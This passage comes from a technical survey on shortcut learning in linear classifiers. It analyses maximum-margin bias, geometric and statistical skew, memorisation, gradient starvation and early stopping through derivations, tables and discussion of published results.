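Corollary 1 has the same problem. The permitted number of minority examples doesn't reach one until n is about 110 million. The permitted share of minority examples shrinks as n grows, so collecting more data does not make the corollary apply to ordinary datasets. If the minority makes up 5% of the data, Theorem 1 can apply only when there are vastly more weights than examples, and Corollary 1 never applies.

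This counts against using the theorem to explain the run, but not against the theorem's conclusion. The constants come from general-purpose probability bounds and from a proof that does not optimise them, and such constants are often far too pessimistic. The theorem shows that the maximum-margin classifier can depend mainly on a shortcut even when a perfect stable feature is available. Finding out whether it does so at realistic sizes requires a better estimate of V.

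### What the maximum-margin classifier does at realistic sizes

The simplified formula already gives a reason for doubt. For k = 100 and d = 300, m = 0.43, so the stable feature would contribute more than the shortcut. The overlaps are also severe in this case. If the classifier relied only on the shortcut for the majority, the noise weights would shift each majority margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.15, which is larger than the shortcut's contribution of 1.

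For Gaussian noise, a standard result about random points takes all the overlaps into account. Suppose the noise weights have norm r and must add at least tᵢ to the margin of each example i. When n and d are large, such weights exist if

Σᵢ E[max(0, g + tᵢ/r)²] < d − 2,

and do not exist if the sum is larger than d − 2. Here g is a standard normal variable and E denotes its average. The required amounts are tᵢ = 1 − a − c for the majority and 1 − a + c for the minority. Minimising a² + c²/B² + r² under this condition gives the approximate contributions in the maximum-margin classifier. The table shows them for n = 1,000 and B = 10:

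| d | Minority size k | Stable, shortcut (simplified) | Stable, shortcut (with overlaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.24, 1.25 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.56, 0.62 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.99, 0.09 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0 |

(With overlaps, the two contributions can add up to more than 1, because the majority needs some slack to absorb the noise.)

The first two rows support Puli and colleagues. The shortcut dominates in both, with fewer weights than examples and at sizes far below those the theorem covers. In the second row it dominates only narrowly, and the predicted accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed is about 51%. This fits another of their experiments, in which they measured a test accuracy of about 50% with d = 800 and a very small penalty on the squared norm. A penalty that small should lead to nearly the same direction as the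 maximum-margin classifier. Larger penalties lowered the accuracy. Their explanation is that when the norm is limited, the classifier gets a lower loss from the shortcut and the noise than from the stable feature.

The third row, the run with d = 300, is a problem for their account. The maximum-margin classifier for this run depends almost entirely on the stable feature and would classify nearly every new example correctly in both groups. The classifier they trained was right on about 30% of new minority examples, so it must have been far from the maximum-margin direction after 50,000 epochs, even though its training loss was tiny. The formula is only approximate at this size, but 300 is well below the d of about 750 at which the shortcut starts to dominate with 100 minority examples.

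The last row similarly implies that the weight the trained classifier gave the shortcut in their example with 200 coordinates, where it made no test errors, is left over from earlier training. With so few noise coordinates, the shortcut and the noise together cannot separate the training set, so in the limit the classifier uses only the stable feature.

The run that introduces the argument therefore mostly illustrates how slowly the direction of the weights converges. The training method may matter too. Puli and colleagues do not name the optimiser for this run, and *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* proves that, in linear models, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch, suppresses shortcut reliance, while full gradient descent does not. The maximum-margin argument is sound, but it applies to datasets with a smaller minority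 or more noise coordinates than this one has.

### Uniform margins

If classifiers rely on the shortcut because training favours large margins, training that favours something else might prevent this. Puli and colleagues observe that a classifier that uses only a perfect stable feature gives every example the same margin. Maximising the margin does not require the margins to be equal.

Their Theorem 2 applies to the same data model with d < n. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same margin b > 0, then with probability 1 its weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0), so the shortcut and all the noise coordinates get zero weight. Unlike Theorem 1, this result involves no large constants, and it covers the run with d = 300.

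The proof comes down to counting equations. Take the stable feature and the shortcut to one side, and uniform margins require the noise weights v to satisfy

v·(yᵢδᵢ) = b − a − c for every majority example, and
v·(yᵢδᵢ) = b − a + c for every minority example.

Because there are more equations than unknowns and the noise values are random, weights chosen to satisfy some of the equations have probability zero of satisfying the others. The one exception is v = 0 with both right-hand sides equal to zero. Then b = a + c and b = a − c, so c = 0 and a = b. The argument needs at least one example from each group, because otherwise one of these two equations is missing and the shortcut could replace the stable feature.

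The theorem is about classifiers whose margins are exactly uniform. Such a classifier always exists when there is a perfect stable feature, but a few wrong labels would rule it out when d < n. Puli and colleagues then designed losses that penalise large margins to push training towards uniform ones. Only experiments can show whether these losses work in practice.

The condition d < n is also essential. With more weights than examples, the noise features can offset any difference in margin exactly, so many classifiers have uniform margins and some of them depend on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing among them with a penalty on the norm. But on their own data model, a small norm can favour the shortcut even when all the margins are equal. With n = 1,000, k = 100, B = 10 and d = 10,000, the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every example a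 margin of exactly 1 gets about 0.70 from the shortcut and 0.04 from the stable feature. This result is close to the objection of Lim and colleagues that the maximum-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut reliance.

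## The case that the geometry of the data decides

A preference for large margins is not enough to make a classifier rely on shortcuts. In the four-point version of Waterbirds, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background even if 99% of the images have matching backgrounds. Nagarajan and colleagues, who used this dataset, argue that real data differs from it because classifying the minority group by stable features requires a much smaller weight norm than classifying the whole dataset that way.

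### Moving the minority group

We can show the effect by changing the four points slightly. We multiply each input by its label, write the stable coordinate first, and put every majority example at (1, 1) and every minority example at (c, −1). The shortcut is now the same size as the stable feature in the majority. The minority birds are as hard to recognise as the majority birds if c is 1, and easier if c is larger.

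The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector (w₁, w₂) with w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and c·w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. For c between 1 and 3, both constraints hold with equality, which gives

w₁ = 2/(c + 1), w₂ = (c − 1)/(c + 1).

| c | Weights (stable, shortcut) | Squared norm | Margin at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2/3, 1/3) | 0.56 | 1/3 |
| 3 | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is for a hard bird on the wrong background, which the training set contains only when c = 1. At c = 2 the classifier relies on the shortcut but still classifies this bird correctly. At c = 3 the bird lies exactly on the boundary. Above c = 3 the weights stay at (1/2, 1/2), because these are the smallest-norm weights that fit the majority alone and the minority no longer constrains the solution.

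In all three cases, the stable feature determines the label perfectly and separates the data by itself. The shortcut does not separate the data by itself, but the classifier still uses it because it helps exactly the examples whose stable feature is weak. In the data model of Puli and colleagues, a shortcut could gain weight only if it and the noise together separated the training set. That rule depended on the stable feature having the same size in every example.

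The shortcut also has to be larger than the stable feature to dominate. If it has size B, the contributions to the majority margin are still 2/(c + 1) and (c − 1)/(c + 1), but they now change until c reaches 1 + 2B². With B = 2 and c = 5, the stable feature contributes 1/3 and the shortcut 2/3, so the classifier misclassifies every hard bird on the wrong background. Adding one such bird to the training set would bring the shortcut's weight back to zero.

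### Geometric skew

Real images have many stable coordinates, so "easier" needs a more general definition. Let W be the smallest weight norm that, without the shortcut coordinate, gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let M be the smallest norm that does so for the minority group alone. M cannot exceed W because it is subject to fewer constraints. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. We can measure it by the ratio r = M/W, and a smaller r means a larger skew. In the example above r is 1/c, and in the four-point dataset it is 1.

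They tested whether ordinary image data has this property using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the task of separating 0–4 from 5–9. They turned each image into 50,000 random features (random weighted sums of the pixels, with negative results set to zero), which is enough to make training sets of up to 6,400 images linearly separable. The norm of the maximum-margin classifier grew with the number of training images, as it also did for two classes of CIFAR-10. A minority group is a small sample, so a classifier can separate it with a smaller norm than the whole dataset requires.

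They then added a shortcut with the value 100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the other features taken together. They varied the share of training images on which the shortcut matched the label from 50% to 100%. It never matched at test time. The more often it matched in training, the lower the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy.

The fall in accuracy does not favour either account. A stronger correlation leaves a smaller minority, and both the geometric explanation and the margin account predict more reliance on the shortcut when the minority is smaller. The growth of the norms is more specific evidence.

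### What the skew implies for the shortcut's weight

Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues turns the skew into bounds. For a shortcut of size 1, the informal version says that the maximum-margin classifier gives it a weight w satisfying

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

The theorem covers what they call easy-to-learn tasks, which meet five conditions:

- The stable features determine the label.
- Their distribution is the same in training and in use.
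- Once the label is known, the shortcut carries no further information about them.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training.
- The shortcut has a coordinate of its own.

Each condition rules out a simpler reason for failure. Suppose the last condition does not hold because the inputs are a stable feature of ±1 and a second coordinate equal to that feature plus a shortcut of ±0.5. The second coordinate always has the right sign, so the maximum-margin classifier uses it to increase the margin. Its weights are proportional to (2, 1) even if the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label.

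Both bounds come from comparing norms. Let s be the shortcut's contribution to a majority margin.

The upper bound follows from the minority examples, where the shortcut reduces every margin by s. The other coordinates must therefore contribute at least 1 + s on those examples, which requires a norm of at least (1 + s)M. The whole classifier's norm is at most W, because W is the norm needed without the shortcut. So (1 + s)M ≤ W, and s is at most 1/r − 1. When there is no skew, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight.

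For the lower bound, consider a classifier in which the shortcut contributes 1 and the other coordinates use twice the weights that fit the minority. Minority margins are then at least 2 − 1 = 1. Majority margins are also at least 1 provided that the weights for the minority do not push any majority example to the wrong side. (The full theorem builds this requirement into M, and the measured norms barely changed.) For a shortcut of size B, the squared norm is

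4M² + 1/B².

The maximum-margin classifier cannot cost more than this. But if its shortcut contributes s, with s below 1, the other coordinates must supply at least 1 − s on every example, at a norm of at least (1 − s)W. Combining the two gives

s ≥ 1 − √(4r² + 1/(B²W²)).

If the minority also needs less than about half the norm of the majority, the shortcut's weight has the sign that helps the majority.

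The proof gives a sharper dependence on r than the stated theorem. With r = 0.1 and a very large shortcut, the proof guarantees a contribution of at least 0.8, while the informal version guarantees only 0.37. The informal version also drops the term 1/(B²W²), so it can be false when B and W are small. In the two-coordinate example with c = 100 and B = 1, it gives a lower bound of 0.8 on the shortcut's weight, but the true value is 0.5. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not intend the bounds to be numerically tight. The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how much a particular classifier relies on a shortcut.

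### When more data removes the skew

The theorem assumes that the norms grow. Nagarajan and colleagues do not explain why they do, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples. If so, whether the skew persists in a large dataset depends on how hard the hardest examples are.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied a case in which the difference between the minority's and majority's smallest distances from the boundary disappears with enough data. Their data has one stable feature, whose size is uniformly distributed between 0.1 and a fixed maximum, and a shortcut of ±1. With few minority examples, the nearest one is usually much more than 0.1 from the boundary. As the sample grows, that distance approaches 0.1, the same limit as for the majority.

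Suppose that the maximum is 1 and the minority makes up 10% of the data. With 100 examples, the nearest majority example lies at about 0.11 on average and the nearest minority example at about 0.18. Using their ratio, about 1.65, as c in the earlier formula gives the shortcut a contribution of about 0.25. With 10,000 examples, the average distances are 0.1001 and 0.1009, and the shortcut's contribution is about 0.004. The contribution falls even though the correlation is unchanged, because the larger minority includes birds as hard as the hardest in the majority.

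The outcome can differ when extreme examples are common. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to show that a linear classifier's worst-group accuracy depends on the tails of the data distribution. If the tails follow a power law, the larger group's most extreme example stays farther out than the smaller group's by a roughly constant factor, however much data one collects. The paper also shows that with heavy tails, discarding examples from the larger group until the groups are equal in size restores the classifier's symmetry and improves its worst-group accuracy.

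### Extra dimensions and memorisation

Skew can also arise because a model has enough dimensions to memorise a small group with little increase in the norm of its weights. Sagawa and colleagues analysed this in overparameterised models, which have more weights than they need to fit the training data. In their linear model, each example has one noisy stable coordinate, one noisy shortcut coordinate and N noise coordinates. They scaled the noise so that each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ², however large N is.

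When N is large, the classifier can memorise examples through their noise vectors, as in the data model of Puli and colleagues. Each memorised example adds an amount proportional to 1/σ² to the squared norm.

They compare two ways of fitting the data:

- A classifier that ignores the stable feature has to memorise only the minority. Its squared norm can be as low as a constant plus a multiple of k/σ², where k is the size of the minority.
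- A classifier that ignores the shortcut has to memorise every example whose noisy stable feature is too weak or has the wrong sign. Such examples are a fixed fraction of both groups, so its squared norm is at least a multiple of n/σ², where n is the total number of examples.

If the minority is a small enough part of the data, relying on the shortcut requires a smaller weight norm. Under further conditions on the noise, their main theorem shows that with enough noise coordinates the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples in its worst group. With no noise coordinates and extra weight on minority examples in the loss, the worst-group error can be below a quarter. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them, or more than 200,000 examples in total. Waterbirds has 19 majority examples for each minority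 example.

Their experiments showed the same pattern at more ordinary sizes. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random features of a fixed image network, again giving minority examples extra weight. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model with only 90 features, which did not fit the training set perfectly. Among models large enough to make no training errors, the lowest was 42.4%. In simulations, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error than small ones when the two groups were equal in size or when noise replaced the shortcut.

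Extra dimensions explain only part of the poor worst-group accuracy, because small models also had it when the minority was not given extra weight. When the stable feature is noisy, the shortcut is useful even to a model too small to memorise anything.

Noise in the stable feature also makes the squared norm needed to use it grow with n. With a perfect stable feature of size 1, a classifier can fit any number of examples with a squared norm of 1. A shortcut of the same size already requires that much before the classifier memorises any minority examples. This is why Puli and colleagues, who study a perfect stable feature, need a shortcut of larger scale, and why the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues doesn't settle the case of a perfect stable feature.

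### Shortcuts without exceptions

The skew is most extreme when the minority is empty, because the classifier then has no minority examples to fit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes this case with several shortcuts at once. The stable feature has size A and always agrees with the label. Some shortcuts also always agree with the label, each with its own size B. Others vary at random because someone has edited the training images, for example by replacing backgrounds.

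The maximum-margin classifier then weights the stable feature and each unedited shortcut in proportion to its size, and gives the randomised shortcuts no weight. This holds if some weighted average of the training examples cancels out the randomised shortcuts, as happens when a pattern of their values and its exact opposite both occur. Only the features that always agree with the label remain in that average. The smallest margin cannot exceed the weighted average margin, which for a fixed norm is largest when the weights are proportional to the sizes of those features.

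A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its size, and its weight is proportional to its size, so the contribution is proportional to the square of the size. Suppose A² = 1 and two shortcuts each have B² = 0.8. If one shortcut flips, the total is 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1 and the prediction stays correct. If both flip, the total is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the prediction is wrong. A test that flips one shortcut at a time would miss this failure.

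Alavi also shows that one mislabelled example can take all the weight off the stable feature. This can happen when an edit accidentally replaces the bird but keeps the old label. If the input contains only the stable feature and one shortcut, the ordinary examples are at (A, B) and the corrupted one is at (−A, B). This is the four-point dataset with the roles reversed. Only the stable feature now has an exception, so the maximum-margin classifier puts all its weight on the shortcut. The same happens when the input also contains randomised shortcuts, provided some uncorrupted example has the opposite randomised values to the corrupted one. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one such error drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 gradient steps, when the classifier fitted the corrupted example.

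This result depends on the shortcut having no exceptions. Adding one correct example with a flipped shortcut doesn't always restore a positive weight on the stable feature, although Alavi remarks that it would. With one shortcut and no other coordinates, the flipped example is at (A, −B), directly opposite the corrupted one, so no linear classifier can fit both.

The result also depends on having no noise coordinates that the classifier could use to fit the corrupted example. With A = B = 1 and 300 noise coordinates of variance 1, the classifier could memorise that example with only a small increase in weight norm, and the stable feature and the shortcut would contribute about equally to the other margins. The pure shortcut classifier is therefore an extreme case, but even with the noise coordinates, a perfect shortcut contributes about as much as a nearly perfect stable feature of the same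 size.

### Whether geometry rivals the margin account

If geometry decides what the maximum-margin classifier uses, changing the geometry should change the result even if training still maximises the margin. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) supports this, using the same type of synthetic data as Puli and colleagues. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, so the shortcut loses the advantage of its larger scale. The maximum-margin classifier relies on the shortcut when its scale is large enough, but after whitening it depends mostly on the stable feature, in the limit that the paper analyses.

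Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with smaller, balanced training sets also support this view. Removing majority examples lets a classifier use the stable feature with a smaller weight norm, because it has fewer examples to memorise. On CelebA, large image networks trained on all the data with extra weight on the minority had worst-group errors above 60%. Training on a balanced 3.4% of the data reduced that error to 15.1%.

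None of this contradicts the margin account. The data model of Puli and colleagues meets all five conditions for an easy-to-learn task if we count the noise coordinates among the non-shortcut features. We can therefore calculate the skew for the datasets considered earlier, with 1,000 examples and B = 10, using the same approximation for Gaussian noise:

| d | Minority size k | Skew ratio r | Stable contribution | Shortcut contribution |
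|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |

The shortcut dominates when the skew is large and loses its weight as the skew shrinks. In the last row some skew remains but the shortcut gets no weight, so skew is necessary but not sufficient for reliance here. The theorem of Puli and colleagues describes a case where noise coordinates create the skew. The geometric account also covers data without noise, where hard examples create it.

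On this evidence, the geometry of the data mostly completes the margin account. The maximum-margin bias explains why gradient descent favors a classifier with a small weight norm, but whether that classifier uses the shortcut depends on the geometry.

The two accounts do differ on uniform margins. A classifier that uses only a perfect stable feature has uniform margins in the data of Puli and colleagues, but not when some examples have a stronger stable feature than others. In the two-coordinate example with c = 2, using only the stable feature gives margins of 1 and 2, and the only weights that make both margins equal to 1 are (2/3, 1/3), which are also the maximum-margin weights. With c = 5 and B = 1, equal margins require weights of (1/3, 2/3), which give the shortcut more weight than the stable feature, whereas the maximum-margin weights are (1/2, 1/2).

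The geometric account's upper bound applies only to the maximum-margin classifier. The four-point dataset has no skew, but gradient descent run on it for any realistic time still gives the background some weight.

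## The case that the course of training decides

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, and its maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. But when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on such data, the background's share of the weights seemed to stall instead of falling to zero, and it stalled at a higher level when the majority was larger. They attribute this to a statistical skew, in which unequal group sizes pull gradient descent towards the shortcut early in training and later training corrects this very slowly. If they are right, what a classifier relies on depends partly on when training stops.

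### The four-point dataset over time

Suppose the background has size 1, so majority images are at (1, 1) and minority images are at (1, −1). Let p be the majority's share of the images. If the weights start at zero, every image has the same coefficient in the first gradient step, so the step points along the average image, (1, 2p − 1). With p = 0.9, this step gives the background 0.8 times as much weight as the bird.

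For the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training run exactly. As before, let a be the stable feature's contribution to a majority margin and c the shortcut's. They change at the rates

da/dt = p e^(−(a + c)) + (1 − p) e^(−(a − c)),

dc/dt = p e^(−(a + c)) − (1 − p) e^(−(a − c)).

Adding the equations shows that the majority margin, a + c, grows at the rate 2p e^(−(a + c)). Subtracting them shows that the minority margin, a − c, grows at the rate 2(1 − p) e^(−(a − c)). Neither rate depends on the other group's margin, so the solution is

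a + c = log(1 + 2pt) and a − c = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The shortcut's contribution is half the difference between these margins:

c = ½ log[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

It levels off at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), while a, which is half the sum, keeps growing like log t. At that level, a majority image's coefficient is smaller than a minority image's by the same factor by which majority images outnumber minority ones, so the two groups' effects on the background's weight cancel.

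A background of size B changes c at B² times the rate but does not raise the ceiling. For p = 0.9, the ceiling is 1.10:

| Time t | Stable, shortcut (B = 1) | Ratio | Stable, shortcut (B = 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.52, 0.93 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 2.02, 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.96, 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 6.40, 1.10 | 0.17 | 6.40, 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30, 1.10 | 0.08 | 13.30, 1.10 | 0.08 |

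Time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Nagarajan and colleagues used a step size of 0.001, so they would have needed a million steps to reach t = 1,000 and a billion to reach t = 1,000,000. This is why the background's share seems to have stopped falling.

They explain the slow decline by saying that later gradients, which shrink with the loss, take exponentially long to remove what the shortcut gained in the early steps. In their exact solution, though, the shortcut's contribution only rises, and the ratio falls because the stable feature's contribution grows faster. The results with the logistic loss are almost identical. The shortcut's contribution rises to about 1.14, then drifts back towards 1.10, and the ratio at t = 1,000 is again 0.17.

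### Weight without errors

With B = 1, the minority margin is log(1 + 2(1 − p)t), which is positive as soon as training starts. The classifier puts weight on the shortcut throughout training, but this never causes an error on any of the four points.

A larger background causes errors at first. With B = 2, the shortcut dominates early on and the classifier gets every minority image wrong until about t = 3. But c can't exceed 1.10, so the errors stop permanently by the time the stable feature's contribution passes that value. Even with an extremely large background, this happens at about t = 3.3. It takes longer with a more lopsided dataset, because the time needed is roughly 1/(2(1 − p)) when the minority is small. With p = 0.999 and a very large background, the errors last until about t = 480.

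The remaining weight can still cause errors if new images differ from the training images. At t = 1,000, the classifier would misclassify a bird on the wrong background if the bird's stable feature were less than 17% as strong as in training, or if the background were more than about six times as strong. Training a thousand times longer roughly halves the first threshold and doubles the second.

So in this example, statistical skew produces the weakest of the three kinds of reliance, a nonzero weight on the shortcut, for any practical length of training. The shortcut dominates only briefly, and only if it is larger than the stable feature.

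### The theorem for other datasets

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to any task that meets their five conditions for being easy to learn, with any number of stable coordinates. To rule out geometric skew, they require the stable features to have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. They also assume exponential loss, infinitely small steps and weights that start at zero.

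Let Q be the largest margin that the maximum-margin classifier gives any training example, and let h = 2(2Q − 1)/B². Then, at large t, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable features' contribution lies between constant multiples of

log[(h + p) / (h + √(p(1 − p)))] / (Q log t) and log[p/(1 − p)] / log t.

Earlier work had proved that the ratio can fall as slowly as 1/log t. The dependence on p is new. Both bounds are zero when the groups are equal in size, and both increase with the majority's share.

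The upper bound comes from the same ceiling as before. Because the stable features have the same distribution in both groups, the rate of change of c splits into two factors:

dc/dt = B² E · [p e^(−c) − (1 − p) e^c],

where E is the average of e^(−s) over the training examples and s is the stable features' contribution to an example's margin. E is always positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket, which is positive below ½ log(p/(1 − p)) and negative above it. If c starts at zero, it can never cross that value. Meanwhile, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the stable features' contribution grows like log t on every example.

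For the lower bound, they show that E shrinks slowly enough for the shortcut to gain some weight. This result can be strengthened. While c is between zero and its ceiling, E is at least as large as the training loss, which cannot fall faster than a multiple of 1/t. The total push towards the ceiling therefore grows without bound, and c approaches ½ log(p/(1 − p)) on every dataset that the theorem covers.

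This value is fairly small, at 1.10 when the majority makes up 90% of the data, 1.47 at 95% (as in Waterbirds), and 2.30 at 99%. It grows only logarithmically as the correlation strengthens, and it does not depend on the size of the shortcut. The maximum-margin classifier can behave differently under geometric skew, where the shortcut's contribution grows in proportion to the stable feature's, so more training never makes it negligible.

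### Duplicating the majority

In ordinary data, a small minority group creates both kinds of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by duplicating examples, which changes the group sizes but not the maximum-margin classifier.

They made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST digits, one in which a shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. The shortcut was an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. These 60,000 images formed the control set, which had neither skew. For the skewed set, they duplicated the majority images until these outnumbered the minority images by 10 to 1, which gave 330,000 images.

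They then trained a fully connected network on each set and tested it while varying the strength of the shortcut and its agreement with the label. The network trained with the duplicates was more vulnerable to these changes. They found the same with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the shortcut was a coloured line and the duplicates increased the training set from 50,000 images to 455,000.

If both networks make the same number of passes through their data, the one with duplicates takes 5.5 times as many gradient steps on MNIST and about nine times as many on CIFAR-10. This makes the result more convincing, because under the linear theory, extra steps should reduce reliance on the shortcut, but the networks that took them relied on it more. However, the CIFAR-10 control network wasn't completely robust either, even though its training set had no skew. The experimenters suspect causes specific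 to neural networks.

A linear version of the experiment used a dataset for predicting obesity from 20 features, with use of public transport as the shortcut. Two training sets of 500 examples had equal numbers of distinct majority and minority examples, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one and 85% in the other. Even after 10,000 epochs, far more than the classifier needed to fit every example, the shortcut's share of the weight norm was still falling slowly towards its limit near zero. It fell more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

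That result agrees with the theorem, but it is evidence about weight, not errors, so there is little evidence that statistical skew alone causes many mistakes in linear classifiers. The paper's test of geometric skew on the same data did show errors. With 581 majority examples and 10 minority examples, the maximum-margin classifier was right on 99.5% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and 57.2% of those where it disagreed.

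### Rough alignment comes early

Bao shows that the weights point roughly towards the maximum-margin classifier quite early in training, after a few dozen steps in simulations. This might seem to conflict with the slow convergence.

Bao measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the maximum-margin classifier, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The analysis uses the average exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, and γ is again the largest possible minimum margin for weights of norm 1. Bao's main theorem is that the cosine reaches 1 − δ within a time of order exp(exp(−δ)), with constants that depend on the dataset. The theorem applies only if δ is above a threshold that also depends on the dataset, so in general it guarantees alignment only up to a cosine of about γ. This improves to about √γ for datasets whose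 average margin is close to its maximum of 1.

The threshold comes from the geometry of the proof. The negative gradient is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient, so its component in the maximum-margin direction is at least γ times the sum of those coefficients. When the classifier's weights are far from that direction, this component guarantees that they turn towards it. Once they are fairly close, the gradient may mostly lengthen the weights, and the proof no longer guarantees that they keep turning.

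The simulations used 50 points in two dimensions and weights that started near zero:

| γ | Steps to cosine γ | Steps to cosine √γ | Steps to cosine 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 39 | 195 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 25 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 20 | 115 |

These are much better evidence of fast alignment than the theorem. When γ = 0.5 and the weights start perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction, the proof's explicit bound on the time to reach a cosine of about 0.5 exceeds 10⁸⁹⁰, even with the most favourable constants. Bao also proves a lower bound on the time with the same double exponential, but that doesn't make the constants realistic.

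A classifier can also be roughly aligned with the maximum-margin direction and still depend on a shortcut. In the four-point dataset with a background of size 2, scaled so that each input has length 1, γ is 0.447, so the theorem guarantees a cosine of only 0.447. Weights proportional to (1, 2) reach that level, yet with them the background contributes four times as much to a majority margin as the bird. If 95% of the images belong to the majority, the first gradient step from zero points along (1, 1.8). Its cosine is 0.49, already above the guaranteed level, but the classifier gets every minority image wrong.

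A classifier with closer alignment can also rely substantially on the shortcut. The ratio of 0.17 at t = 1,000 with B = 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.986. If a shortcut has size 10, it can contribute up to 45% as much as a stable feature of size 1 even when the cosine is 0.999. The cosine doesn't account for feature size, and a small weight on a large feature can change many predictions.

The two results are therefore compatible. When the weights start near zero, the first few steps follow the average training example. That average usually points roughly towards the maximum-margin classifier, and it also contains the shortcut in proportion to the shortcut's correlation with the label.

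### Gradient starvation

On the four points, the stable feature eventually outweighs the shortcut because no other feature can fit the minority. The outcome may differ if other features can fit the minority first. *Gradient starvation* occurs when learning one feature removes the gradient from which the classifier would have learned another.

This happens because an example's coefficient in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows. Under the logistic loss, if one feature alone raises the margin from 0 to 5, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.0067, and the example's contribution to the gradient for every other feature becomes about 75 times smaller than at the start.

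*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for features that differ in frequency. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them. A linear version shows how strong the effect can be. Let 90% of the examples be at (1, 0) and 10% at (1, 1), and train with the exponential loss from zero. By the time the first weight reaches 10, the second has reached only 0.71. Without the first feature, the second weight would have reached 7.7 in the same time. The second weight keeps growing, but only like log log t. (This is one of the exceptional datasets in the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, because the examples at (1, 1) are support vectors with a multiplier of zero.)

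*Gradient Starvation* (2020) applies the idea to features that a network learns at different speeds. In its first example, a small neural network is trained with the cross-entropy loss on a two-dimensional task. When no straight line separates the classes, the network uses both coordinates. If the points are shifted slightly so that the classes become linearly separable, the network learns to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

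A shortcut soon gives the majority examples large margins, so most of the remaining gradient for the stable feature comes from the minority. If the input contains enough noise coordinates, the classifier can also memorise the minority, and then hardly any gradient remains from either group.

The course of training probably decides the outcome in Puli and colleagues' 1,000-example run with 300 coordinates, where the maximum-margin classifier would depend almost entirely on the stable feature. Unequal group sizes alone cannot explain the errors on new minority examples, because without noise those errors would end at about t = 3.3. By the end of the run, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹. Inputs have a length of about 20, so the gradient's length was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a step of size 1 would barely have changed the weights.

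Puli and colleagues nevertheless reject the theory in *Gradient Starvation* as an explanation for their data. They say its analysis assumes that the feature representations of different examples all have the same small inner product, and they show that a linear model on their data violates this assumption. With a shortcut of size 10, the inner product of two inputs is around 100 if their shortcuts match and around −100 if they do not. They add that spectral decoupling, the remedy derived from the theory, still works on their data, so its success there needs another explanation.

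The objection is sound, but it concerns a particular lemma. The coefficients shrink in any linear classifier with a logistic loss, whether or not that assumption holds. Puli and colleagues also question a related theory, simplicity bias, which holds that networks learn simple features first. They point out that an early preference for one feature does not explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive one later. Starvation helps to explain this, because by then very little gradient is left to learn from.

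Still, a linear classifier on separable data converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier even when starvation occurs, so any feature that the maximum-margin classifier uses eventually gets its share of the weights. In the example with points at (1, 0) and (1, 1), the second feature's share goes to zero because the maximum-margin classifier is (1, 0). Starvation therefore explains why training can take so long to reach its limit, which the geometry of the data determines.

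### Stopping early

On the four-point dataset, stopping early leaves the classifier more reliant on the shortcut, but there are good reasons to stop early in other problems. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares early-stopped gradient descent with gradient descent that continues to its limit.

In their setting, the inputs are normally distributed and a true logistic model gives the probability of each label. The labels are therefore noisy, so even the best classifier makes errors on new data. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some linear classifier fits every training label, including the noisy ones.

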